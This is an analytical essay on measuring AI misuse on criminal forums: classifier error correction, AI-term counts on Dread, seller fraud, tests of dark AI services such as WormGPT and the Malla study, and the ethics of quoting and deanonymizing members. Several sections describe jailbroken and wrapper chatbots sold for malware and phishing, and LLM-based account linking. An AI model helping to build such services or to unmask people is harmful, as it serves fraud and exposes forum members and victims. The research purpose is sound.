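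Models do much better on cleaner text. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on 1,000 artificial social media posts about academic research. The best cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time and could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But a post got a reference label only if three leading models agreed on it, which would tend to remove the kind of hard cases found in real forum posts.

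A small model that can run on a researcher's own computer did far worse on sarcasm, agreeing with only 4% of the labels on the most sarcastic posts. This is a problem for forum research because a team may want to use such a model to keep members' posts off a company's servers, and forum members are often sarcastic about AI tools. A model that misses the sarcasm could classify "great, another GPT wrapper for $60" as a recommendation.

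### Human coders and how far they agree

All these tests depend on coders reading posts correctly. Hoheisel and colleagues call their hand labels "ground truth", but that term strictly means independent knowledge of what happened, and coders can agree only on what a member claims.

Annotators also disagree about what posts mean. The three who labelled posts for Caines and colleagues agreed fairly well on the type of post but much less on the writer's intent. Intent matters more for AI misuse, because the same question about a chatbot can come from a fraudster or from someone who is just curious.

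Simple percentage agreement can hide this problem when a subject is rare. Suppose two coders read 1,000 posts and each marks 20 as AI misuse, but they agree on only ten of those. They also agree that 970 posts are something else, so their overall agreement is 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that they would reach by chance:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Kappa is (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed agreement between two coders and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two coders each mark 2% of posts as misuse and agree on 98% of all posts, their agreement looks high, but marking 2% at random would produce 96.08% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, and the coders should probably rewrite their definition of misuse before they label more posts.

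How a team handles disagreements between coders also affects its accuracy figures. For *Lost in Translation*, a third person labelled any post on which two coders had no label in common, and the team left out posts that still had no consensus. Leaving out these posts is sensible for training a classifier, but it probably makes the test posts easier to classify than the forum's posts as a whole.

### Correcting a count for errors

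A team that knows how often its classifier makes mistakes can correct the share of posts it reports. Let *p* be the true share of posts about AI, *q* the share that the classifier flags, and *r* its recall. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of posts not about AI that it wrongly flags. The flagged posts are the true cases it caught plus its false alarms:

*q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Rearranging gives the true share:

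*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose 300 of 100,000 posts are about AI, and a classifier has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 240 of the 300 posts about AI and 997 of the other 99,700. The total is 1,237 flagged posts, or 1.24% of all posts, which is about four times the true share. Only 19% of the flagged posts are about AI. The formula recovers the true share: (0.01237 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.003, or 0.3%.

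When the subject is rare, however, a small error in the estimate of *f* can greatly change the corrected share. If the team estimated the false-positive rate at 0.8%, the corrected share would be 0.55%, but at 1.2% it would be 0.05%. To measure a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the team would have to check about 9,500 posts that are not about AI.

An error rate that is tolerable for a common subject can be far too high for a rare one. If 0.3% of a forum's posts were about AI, and a classifier mislabeled about 17% of both AI posts and other posts, it would flag about 17% of the forum's posts, and only about one in 70 of those would be about AI.

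For a rare subject it is usually easier to read the flagged posts, or a random sample of them, and measure precision directly. The true number is then

flagged posts × precision / recall

In the example, 1,237 × 0.194 / 0.80 gives 300. Recall is still hard to measure because the 60 missed posts are scattered among almost 99,000 others. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain one of them or none. The team can sample more heavily where AI talk is likely, such as in replies to flagged posts, but that sample would not represent the forum. Both methods also assume that error rates stay the same. If members invent new slang for chatbots, recall will fall and AI talk may seem to decline.

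### How much AI talk there is on Dread

*All the Pieces Matter!*, by Sundriyal and colleagues, is a good example because it includes enough figures to recalculate many of the results. The team studied Dread, a dark web forum that resembles Reddit. They started from its main fraud board and looked at the 20 boards that members there mentioned most. They left out general boards, official marketplace boards and boards with fewer than 100 posts, which left nine boards, including the main fraud board.

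The team collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 and searched them for 32 AI terms. It found 1,102 matches, or 0.30% of the total. "ChatGPT" was the most common term, with 375 matches. WormGPT and four other dark AI names had 109 combined.

| Stage of fraud | Boards | Posts and comments | AI matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
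| Data acquisition | Card fraud, card skimming | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud, refund fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake ID, forgery | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking board supplied 62% of the matches but only 18% of the posts and comments. Without it, the share of posts and comments that matched falls to 0.14%. The identity boards had fewer matches than the fraud boards because they are much smaller. Their members mentioned AI about as often as members of the fraud boards did, although Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI activity in the last three stages as negligible.

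The last two stages do look different, with eight AI matches in 17,698 posts and comments. At the average rate for the other non-hacking boards, they would have had about 25, so their small size does not explain the whole gap. (The 1,102 figure is the total number of AI matches on all nine boards.)

The share also depends on how many comments the crawler collected. AI terms matched 0.40% of posts but only 0.27% of comments, so a crawl with few comments would make AI talk look more common. Some of the same researchers had earlier collected 6,392 posts and 10,120 comments from the hacking board for *Parallel Communities Across the Surface Web and the Dark Web* (Dong, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025), compared with 11,814 and 53,518 in the later study. Posts nearly doubled while comments rose fivefold, which is hard to explain by the passage of time alone.

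Nor do 1,102 matches mean 1,102 people, since about 9% of the accounts in the study wrote almost half of all posts and comments.

### Which terms were on the list

Sundriyal and colleagues checked samples of the matches for each term but do not report precision or recall. Their published list has about 40 entries rather than 32, and some are ambiguous. "Claude" and "DAN" (a well-known jailbreak) are also first names, and the search ignored capitalization. "Gemini" is also a cryptocurrency exchange.

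The strangest term is "KYC verification". KYC stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks carry out, and fraudsters have good reason to discuss these checks whether or not they use AI. The category that includes this term and "DAN" had only 77 matches, so the total would fall by at most 7% even if all of them were false. But the identity boards had only 30 matches in all, so false matches could completely change the result there.

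The list also omits the bare word "AI" and DeepSeek, a Chinese model that became popular in early 2025. The search would therefore have missed someone who wrote "I used AI for the emails." If the search had 90% precision and 60% recall, the true number would be about 1,650, or 0.44%. With 70% precision and 90% recall, it would be about 860, or 0.23%. These error rates are guesses, but in both cases AI talk is well below 1% of the total.

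The team could replace the guesses with measurements by having one person read all 1,102 matches. At a minute each, this would take less than 19 hours, and the reader could also record whether each writer had used AI, sold it or just mentioned it.

### How much AI talk rose after ChatGPT

Sundriyal and colleagues found 83 matches in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release and 1,019 afterwards. They report a 20.3-fold rise, from 1.4 to 29.1 a month. They divided the later matches by 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months, which gives 26.8 a month and an 18.7-fold rise.

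The forum may have been closed during the missing three months. Flashpoint's *Give Me Libre or Give Me Dread* (2023) dates the start of the closure to late November 2022, almost exactly when ChatGPT came out. According to *The return of Dread*, from the data company Webz.io, the forum came back on 6 March 2023. March 2023 through January 2026 is 35 months. However, Sundriyal and colleagues do not give this explanation, and they describe the data as having no long forum-wide silences.

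Leaving out months when the site was down is reasonable if the team does it for both periods, and Flashpoint also reports sustained downtime earlier in 2022. The bigger problem is that the members who came back in March 2023 may have differed from those who were there before the closure, so some changes between the two periods may not be due to ChatGPT.

The published rise is also measured in matches per month, not as a share of all posts and comments. If members wrote more after 2022, AI matches would have risen even if interest in AI had not. Sundriyal and colleagues do not give total activity before and after the release, but their other figures limit how much of the rise this could explain. Monthly activity never went much above 7,500 posts and comments. If it had been that high in all 38 later months, about 88,000 would be left for the earlier period. The share that matched would still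 have risen almost fourfold, from 0.09% to 0.36%.

The real increase in the share was probably much larger than that. About 7,000 of the 17,690 posts on the two card boards date from after ChatGPT's release, so the boards averaged about 184 posts a month both before and after the release. Extra posting therefore explains little or none of the rise on those boards. The same calculation is not possible for the hacking board, which matters most.

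| Calculation | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, using 35 months | 1.4 a month | 29.1 a month | 20.3-fold |
| Using 38 months | 1.4 a month | 26.8 a month | 18.7-fold |
| Using 38 months, without "ChatGPT" | 1.4 a month | At least 16.9 a month | At least 11.8-fold |
| Share of all activity, assuming the largest possible growth in posting | 0.09% | 0.36% | 3.8-fold |

The third row is included because posts could not mention ChatGPT before it existed. Counting posts with a list of mostly new product names will show a rise even if members have only switched from one tool to another.

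The low starting point also makes the ratios unstable. Random variation in the 83 early matches alone could put the overall rise between about 15-fold and 24-fold. The hacking board had only 14 early matches, so its published 79-fold rise is even less certain. Calculated with 38 months, that rise becomes 73-fold, with a plausible range of roughly 43 to 133. These ranges are too narrow because they treat every match as independent, when several can come from the same thread.

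The subject of the early matches is also unclear. Sundriyal and colleagues attribute many of them to talk of machine learning and statistics, but "machine learning" is not on their list. The first match on the hacking board dates from April 2018, two months before OpenAI published its first GPT model. Some early matches may be about deepfakes, and others may have nothing to do with AI.

False matches in the early period would make the rise look too small. If 40 of the 83 early matches were about bank identity checks and all the later ones were correct, the true rise would be about 36-fold. But false matches are unlikely to account for much of the later total. Even if all 83 early matches were wrong and errors continued at the same monthly rate, only about 54 of the 1,019 later matches would be false.

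Discussion of AI on these boards almost certainly increased a lot, but "20-fold" is too precise, and the count is still small because it started at 1.4 a month. To find out whether members' habits changed, a team could track a task instead of a product. For example, it could take every post about writing scam messages since 2018 and record whether the member used a template, translation software, a hired writer or a chatbot.

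## Testing whether forum members tell the truth

A researcher can classify every scraped post correctly and still reach a false conclusion, because the posts may be untrue. Members lie to customers, rivals, moderators and the police.

### Why a post may mislead

Most kinds of deception make AI misuse look more common or more effective than it is. Silence does the opposite.

| Source of error | Example | Likely effect on a study |
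|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent sellers | Someone takes money for a chatbot that does not exist | Overstates what is on sale |
| Advertising | A seller adds "AI" to the name of an old tool | Overstates what AI contributes |
| Boasting | A member invents an income from AI scams | Overstates success |
| Paid or fake reviews | A seller gives free access in return for praise | Overstates quality and sales |
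| Several accounts run by one person | A seller answers their own advert | Overstates the number of people |
| Police or researchers posing as members | An officer asks where to buy a fraud chatbot | Overstates demand |
| Posts written by chatbots | A beginner posts a polished security guide | Overstates skill |
| Silence | A gang with a profitable method tells nobody | Understates use |

Endorsements are hard to interpret. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two new accounts that sold access to ChatGPT, Claude and other models and quickly won praise. The praise could have come from satisfied customers, friends or the sellers' other accounts. Sophos also found a seller advertising an established attack tool with a new connection to Claude. The connection seemed to add convenience rather than a new technique.

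Some members now use chatbots to build a reputation. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found that members posted long, bullet-pointed explanations of basic security, often clearly machine-written, and that other members complained about them. Researchers sometimes compare writing styles to find accounts that belong to the same person. Chatbots may make this method less reliable because they can give each account a different style.

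The hardest problem is members who stay silent, because researchers then have no claim to check. Hughes, Collier and Thomas accept that people who use AI effectively may keep quiet about it, but argue that big improvements in hacking would still show up on the forums, since anyone who could demonstrate them would gain status and customers. They also point out that members do describe success in areas where AI has helped, such as running social media bots. The argument about status and customers works well for sellers and people who want recognition, but it is weaker for a fraud gang that sells nothing to other criminals and does not care about its reputation among them.

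### The argument that cheats drive out honest trade

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) asked why anyone would sell a stolen card for 50 cents if it was worth $2,000. They were writing about chat channels like the one Franklin and colleagues had studied. They argued that many of the sellers were "rippers", the members' word for cheats who take the money and deliver nothing.

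The argument starts from Akerlof's market for lemons. Suppose the quality of goods, *q*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers will accept any price above *q*, and buyers who knew the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*, so every item could sell at a price that suited both sides. But buyers cannot see the quality, so there is a single price, *p*:

1. Only sellers whose goods have a quality below *p* will sell.
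2. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2.
3. For goods of that quality, buyers will pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*.

Since 0.75*p* is less than *p* at any price, nobody buys anything.

Real criminal markets do not collapse this completely, but cheats act like a tax on every purchase. In Herley and Florêncio's example, a stolen card sells for $3.50 and a working one yields $35 on average, because banks block 90% of the fraud. If buyers insist on doubling their money, and *r* is the share of cards that come from cheats, then

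35 × (1 − *r*) = 7

and *r* is 80%. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it depends heavily on how much fraud the banks block. If they blocked 95%, a working card would yield $17.50 and *r* would be 60%. If they blocked 98%, *r* would be zero. Low prices are therefore consistent with rampant cheating, but also with honest sellers and good fraud detection.

Buyers who find an honest seller have good reason to go back, and people who trade together regularly can leave the open market. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected two tiers. Organised groups would operate privately and make most of the money. Newcomers, people looking for partners, people selling goods they could not use themselves, and cheats would stay on the open channels.

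If this is right, adding up adverts greatly overstates real business. The security company Symantec had counted $163 million of stolen card data on offer and estimated its potential value at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio calculated that if a quarter of it sold and the buyers doubled their money, the fraud would come to about $82 million, and they thought even this was too high. None of the market studies they examined on this point documented a confirmed sale.

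The argument applies less well to chatbots than to stolen cards. A card loses value when several people have it, so a very low price suggests that the seller can't use it. A chatbot can serve hundreds of customers at once, so a low price is not suspicious in itself. The seller can also offer a free trial, though a buyer still can't tell whether the service will exist next month.

### Evidence that honest trade survives

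On the channels that Herley and Florêncio described, an exposed cheat could start again under a new nickname. Sellers on forums and marketplaces have more to lose, because a new account has no reputation. There is good evidence that many deliver. The police database of the Hansa market, for example, held more than 300,000 orders. Hughes and colleagues describe another market where members recorded their trades as contracts. Researchers checked 163 of the largest contracts by hand, partly by looking for Bitcoin payments that matched the dates. But a recorded trade can still be fake, because some sellers trade with their own extra accounts.

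In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested sellers of AI products directly. In 2023, with approval from their ethics board, they tried to obtain 14 chatbot services being offered to criminals. They paid for ten and received seven. With so few purchases, the true share of sellers who cheat could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Reviews gave some indication of which products would arrive. The team received all four services that had consistently positive reviews. Members had accused the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT of fraud, and neither product arrived. The accusations were in separate discussions, so a researcher who read only the sales pages would have missed them.

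Escrow should protect buyers better than reviews do, but it works best for single purchases. Someone who buys a year's access to a chatbot can check that it works today but can't confirm that it will still work in six months.

Repeat trade is harder to observe because a buyer who has found a reliable seller can order by private message and leave no public trace. A forum's public posts can therefore include many fake offers and still leave out much of its real trade.

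### What each check can prove

In the 2024 review by Hughes and colleagues, 76.8% of the articles used no external verification. Some of the others used it to test something other than whether members told the truth, such as whether forum talk could predict attacks on particular software.

| Check | What it can prove | What remains unknown | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or testing a product | The product exists and could do certain things that day | Whether offenders buy or use it | Sell or buy |
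| Leaked private messages | Two accounts discussed or agreed a deal | Whether both were honest and the goods arrived | Sell or buy |
| Payment records | Money reached an address | What it was for, and often who received it | Sell or buy |
| Feedback counts | A number of accounts left reviews | Whether they were real customers | Sell or buy |
| Prosecutions | After a conviction, that a person committed a crime | How typical the case is, and whether AI mattered | Use in crime |
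| Interviews | What an offender says when someone asks | Whether it is true | None without other evidence |

Buying a product is the best way to find out whether an advert is genuine, but a researcher's purchase is not evidence that any criminal wanted the product.

Members have less reason to show off in private messages, although a cheat will lie there too. A leak can also make the messages out of date, because members who learn of it may change their habits or move to another forum.

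Estimating sales from feedback counts requires several assumptions. A review may not show how many items the customer bought or what they paid. Sellers who run out of stock sometimes keep an advert online at a very high price to stop anyone ordering. If nine sellers ask $90 and a tenth, who is out of stock, asks $5,000, the mean price is $581, but the median is still $90.

Court files can contain evidence that forums lack, such as a victim's account or the contents of a suspect's computer. A report of an arrest is weaker evidence because it shows only that the police suspected someone.

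No check in the table can reach the fifth rung, increased harm.

### WormGPT from advert to closure

WormGPT was the most famous early dark AI product. In *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini trace it to a March 2023 Hack Forums post announcing that it was in development. It went on sale in June for €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation. The seller described it as a fully customised system rather than a jailbroken ChatGPT. The adverts reach the third rung only in that someone offered a product.

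The product did exist. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that in July the security company SlashNext asked it for a scam email and found the result "remarkably persuasive". One email tested by a company with an interest in the threat is weak evidence of the product's quality. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* reports that a customer published the address of the service's interface, which had no password, so anyone could use it for free.

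Payment records suggest that people bought WormGPT. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses linked to it that received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and they put the revenue at $28,325. However, that total seems to be a mistake. They value 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, when the price that summer was around $30,000 or less. They value 2.4116 ether, another cryptocurrency, at $1,542. Both dollar figures look like the October 2023 price of a single coin. Multiplying these prices by the amounts received gives about $6,470 and $3,720, or roughly $10,200 in total.

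It is also unclear who got the money. On 21 July the seller told customers that WormGPT had no website and that everyone else using the name was a reseller or a scammer. Outpost24 thinks the seller may have sold the project to its developer, who was promoting it through a website and a separate Telegram channel. Lin and colleagues paid through a WormGPT website and received nothing, and the payments they traced continued for about five weeks after the project closed. The records therefore only partly support the third rung, because some of the people who paid for something called WormGPT may have paid a copycat.

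The seller told KrebsOnSecurity that roughly 200 customers had paid, more than twice the number of payments Lin and colleagues found. Some customers could have paid earlier or to other addresses. The seller's story also changed with the audience. The seller said in the interview that WormGPT blocked questions about ransomware and financial crime and performed no better than other uncensored models, but in late July promised users of a Russian-language forum malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

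WormGPT closed on 8 or 9 August, just after KrebsOnSecurity published the seller's identity. In a farewell letter, the seller called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, a free model from 2021, and the seller wrote that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

An admission that damages a product is usually more credible than an advert for it. But this seller had just lost their anonymity and had good reason to make the product sound harmless. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums. Both accounts could be right, since giving a free model some extra training could still produce something no better than a jailbreak.

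Hughes, Collier and Thomas quote almost the same letter, with the product's name removed and the wording altered to protect the writer. They date it to the second quarter of 2024, months after WormGPT closed. Someone may have reposted it, or the date may be wrong, but the two versions should count as one admission.

There is much less evidence for FraudGPT, which appeared in July 2023. Its seller almost immediately claimed more than 3,000 successful users, but also claimed more than 3,000 sales of other criminal goods since 2019, so the user number may have come from that older business. Sancho and Ciancaglini found promotional videos but no concrete proof that the product worked. The seller began deleting the adverts in early August.

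### The Malla study of 2023 products

Lin and colleagues reported 212 malicious AI services, but only 14 were for sale on criminal markets and forums. The other 198 were chatbots that people had set up on two public platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. The team counted one of these chatbots as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer to requests for malicious code, scam websites or phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money.

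The 14 services had 25 adverts between them, and one seller had posted 11 of those. Counting adverts would have made the market look larger than it was.

Every underlying model the team could identify was one of eight existing models. OpenAI made four of them, Anthropic made two, and the other two were modified versions of Meta's Llama. The researchers identified the models from source code, network traffic and information on the hosting pages. For three services, they also trained a classifier to recognise each model's answers, with 87% precision and recall.

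In January 2024 OpenAI retired two of its older models, and three of the services stopped working. This is strong evidence that those three were wrappers, programs that pass a customer's questions to someone else's model.

| Service | Advertised price | What it ran on | Code answers that compiled | Available in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% | No |
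| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | No |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak prompt | 29% | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | No |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | A modified Llama 2 (inferred) | 21% | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak prompt | 11% | Yes |
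| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | Yes |

Price did not reliably indicate quality. Three services that ran on GPT-3.5 scored 67%, 22% and 5%, so a test of one wrapper is weak evidence about another, even if both use the same model. By March 2024 only four of the nine services were available, but 24 of the 25 adverts were still online.

Code that compiles has passed a basic check that a computer can run it, but it may not do what the customer wanted. The team asked for programs to exploit two known software flaws and got 50, of which 22 compiled. None worked against the real software. They then added 17 programs aimed at a third flaw to the 22 and tried all 39 on a training site with deliberately vulnerable software, where seven succeeded.

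The team also showed phishing emails to 83 people. Participants identified the chatbots' emails as phishing 78% of the time, compared with 69% for real phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The test left out senders' addresses, which people often use to spot a fake. The results still suggest that the chatbots' emails were less convincing than those criminals were already sending.

The completed purchases reach the third rung, because sellers took money and delivered something. The FlowGPT chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, which is reasonable evidence for the second rung, although nobody knows how many of the users were offenders. The email test is weak evidence against the fifth rung for products of that period. Worse emails could still increase harm if they let a fraudster contact many more people.

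WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two most publicised products, were among the five that the team never managed to test.

### Services sold in 2025 and 2026

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the market still consists largely of repackaged models. Newer products called WormGPT share no code with the original and often pass questions to Grok or Mixtral, two mainstream models. Rapid7 calls many of the smaller brands short-lived or deceptive. It also says that both beginners and skilled offenders use WormGPT products to write working attack programs. Using those programs in crimes would reach the fourth rung, but Rapid7 presents no cases or test results to support its claim, so its evidence reaches only the third.

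*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports Sophos's direct test of one product, a service called Luciferus. A seller advertised it on a hacking forum in August 2026, claiming that it ran on the seller's own model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Sophos could not confirm this and suspected, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, a free model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The advert listed prices from $35 to $75 a month, but the product's website listed $22 to $47.14.

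Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code. The test supports the third rung because it shows that Luciferus existed and would answer such a request. It does not show that the program worked or that any criminal had bought access.

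Other claims from 2026 have even less support. In April a seller announced Apex AI, a tool for card fraud and writing malware, which Sophos did not test. The seller had positive feedback and seemed to have resolved all the complaints against them in forum dispute sections. This is decent evidence that the seller wanted to keep their customers, but it does not show that the new tool worked as claimed.

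The newer services are probably more capable than those of 2023, because a wrapper is about as capable as the model behind it, and the free models of 2026 are far better than GPT-J 6B. The lack of success stories is therefore more informative than the weakness of the 2023 services. In threads up to December 2025, Hughes, Collier and Thomas found no significant evidence of members describing success with dark AI, either for learning or for building working tools. Satisfied customers may have kept quiet, but many buyers asked questions and complained in public, so it would be surprising if every satisfied customer had stayed silent.

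A better test would compare each product with what its customers could already get for free. A team could give the same requests to a dark AI service, the free model it probably uses and a jailbroken mainstream chatbot, then have people judge the answers, along with an old template from a forum, without knowing the source of each. If the paid service did no better than the template, its sales would be evidence of good marketing rather than of a new criminal capability.

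## Protecting forum members, victims and researchers

Many ways of checking whether a post is true also make its author easier to identify. A researcher who matches usernames across sites or reads leaked messages learns more about the member, and so does anyone who later obtains the data.

### Who can be hurt

A dataset that links a username to a real person could help police prosecute a forum member, or help a cheated customer find them. *Inside LockBit* (2025) examines a leaked database from a ransomware group, which locks victims' files and demands payment. The database listed 75 users with their unencrypted passwords and, for some, contact IDs. The researchers compared the usernames with an earlier leak and concluded that at least seven of the users had probably used the group's previous platform. A team studying AI does not need this information and could delete those columns before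 anyone starts work.

Exposure can also hurt members whose real names stay secret. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, notes that it can lead to harassment or force someone to abandon a pseudonym they have used for years. On a criminal forum, a member who did so would also lose their reputation score. Reagle knew of no case where a research paper had harmed an online user, so the risk is plausible but not well documented.

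Researchers can mislabel lawful users as criminals. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues found that members of a legal marketing forum who also posted on cybercrime forums usually posted little on the cybercrime forums. On the legal forum, they behaved much like other members, so the two groups would be hard to tell apart with software. Researchers who link accounts by username can also mistake two people with the same username for one person.

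Classification errors can do more harm in a list of accounts than in a total. If 60% of a classifier's labels are correct, a team can adjust its total for the error rate. But if the team published the labels beside usernames, 40% of the labels would be wrong, and it would be accusing some people of crimes they had never discussed.

Victims never joined the forum and usually do not know that an archive holds their data. Threads may contain their card numbers, addresses or private photographs. Hutchings and Pastrana found that fraudsters took sexual pictures from sources including social networks and "revenge porn" sites and traded them in packs. Leaving out images does not fully protect victims, because text can name them. Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who claimed to have made AI models of every girl they knew. The team removed from its paper anything that could identify the people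 in such images.

Researchers may also face retaliation. None of the six researchers Hutchings and Holt interviewed had felt unsafe, but some had experienced pranks and attacks. In one case, someone broke into a school's database and changed the parents' phone number listed for a frequently absent child to the researcher's. The researcher then got a call every time the child missed school.

### How people trace quotations

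The easiest way to find out who wrote a post is to paste a quotation from it into a search engine. If the engine has indexed the page, the result shows the writer's username, which leads to everything else they have posted under that name.

*Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) examined 112 health papers that used Twitter data. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet. The team tried to trace the quoted tweets to their account holders and found at least one account holder in 68 of the 81 papers (84%).

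Reagle searched for the original posts quoted in 22 papers about Reddit, using Google, Reddit's own search and RedditSearch, which searched an outside copy of the site. Three papers quoted 41 posts word for word, and Reagle found 38 of them (93%). The other 19 papers claimed to reword their quotations, but Reagle found about 53 of the 135 original posts (39%), including at least one from each of 11 papers.

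Many of the reworded quotations were easy to find because the researchers had barely changed them. One team added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase. Another reworded its quotations but printed the thread titles, which led Reagle to all five posts. A third checked its wording with a Google search that wasn't limited to Reddit. Reagle limited the search to Reddit and the year of the posts, and found 12 of the 17. Disguises worked best when researchers rewrote the quotations thoroughly or drew posts from a dozen or more communities.

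Deleting a post did not always protect its writer. RedditSearch kept copies of some deleted posts, and Reagle traced quotations in four papers to posts that users had deleted.

Search engines cover criminal forums less well, especially those on the dark web or behind a login. But a forum's members can use its own search, and hundreds of academics can search CrimeBB. Other members may be able to trace a quotation that Google cannot find, and they may have the strongest reasons to try. A team should test its disguised quotations on the forum as well as in Google.

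### Disguising a quotation

| Method | Protection for the writer | What other researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word quotation | Very little if the forum is searchable | Nothing |
| Light rewording | Often very little | The exact wording |
| Thorough rewording, tested by searching | Good, unless someone recognises the story | Tone, slang and sometimes the exact claim |
| Composite of several posts | Better, because no single post contains all of it | Any single post to compare it with |
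| Totals only | Best | Examples of what each category means |

Studies of criminal forums differ widely in how they quote posts. Hutchings and Pastrana named Hack Forums and quoted its members word for word, though they removed some identifying details. Jeannot and colleagues replaced usernames and "slightly normalized" some quotations, but they named exploit.in and several services for sale there, so anyone with an account could search for a service and find its seller. This is less intrusive than exposing a beginner who asked a question, because sellers who advertise want customers to find them. Medeiros and colleagues were more careful. They paraphrased every post they quoted, and one of them checked that searches did not find the originals.

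Translating quotations also makes them harder to trace. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026), a study of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, translated its quotations into English and lightly paraphrased them. The same approach would suit Russian forums, although someone could still translate a quotation back and search for distinctive phrases.

Leaving out the forum's name makes tracing harder, but readers then cannot judge how representative the forum is. A team can instead give its language, approximate size and entry rules, though other published figures can reveal the exact size. Medeiros and colleagues did not name the six Reddit communities they studied and gave only upper limits on their sizes, but they printed percentages to two decimal places. The smallest community had fewer than 100 submissions, and only one pair of whole numbers in that range produces its published percentage,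 so a reader can work out the exact size. Rounding the percentage more coarsely would have prevented this.

The main drawback of disguising a quotation is that other scholars can't check it. For example, readers can't tell why Hughes, Collier and Thomas give a later date for what appears to be the WormGPT seller's farewell letter. The original was already public, so disguising it gave the seller little protection.

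Rewording can also change the strength of the evidence. If a member's post, "been using it since March", is reworded as "members find the tool useful", readers can no longer tell that the member claimed to have used it. Composite quotations make this worse. One of Reagle's interviewees presented invented examples of this kind to a group of sociologists, who were upset to learn that the quotations and images were not authentic.

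Keeping a private record makes disguised quotations easier to verify. *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* suggests a spreadsheet of each original phrase, its source and its disguised version. A colleague can then check that the meaning has survived. A team that used CrimeBB could also give the archive the numbers of the posts it quoted, so that other licensed researchers could compare the disguised quotations with the originals.

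*Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* advises researchers to check before publication that quoted posts still exist and to drop any that do not, because the writer may have withdrawn consent. On a criminal forum, a post may instead be missing because a moderator removed it or the site closed. Dropping it is still sensible if another example would make the same point.

### Linking accounts with language models

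A language model can link two accounts that share no phrases, using details such as a job, a town or an unusual hobby. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In their main method, a model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, and software finds the accounts with the most similar summaries. A model then compares the best candidates and rates its confidence in a match, so the system can withhold an answer when confidence is low.

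The team needed to know which accounts belonged to the same person, so it used people who had publicly linked their own accounts, and removed the links and names. In other tests, it split one person's posts into two artificial accounts.

| Test | Correctly matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A model with web search tries to name 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 67% | 90% |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
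| Match 5,000 Reddit users' older posts to newer ones, among 10,000 candidates | About a third | 99% |
| Match Reddit users across film communities | 2.8% | 99% |

In the LinkedIn test, an older method that did not use language models matched only 0.1% at the same precision. People who wrote more were much easier to match. In the film test, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, both at 90% precision.

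The test with older and newer Reddit posts is the most relevant to criminal forums because there was a one-year gap between the two sets, and a banned member might wait a similar time before returning under a new name.

For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, then tested whether models could identify them. The best five of 15 setups identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, and two of those five used models that anyone can download. Masking names and similar details gave little protection. At least one system still identified 85% of a sample of interviews that models had identified before masking. In six setups, 89% to 97% of the answers that the models rated highly confident were correct.

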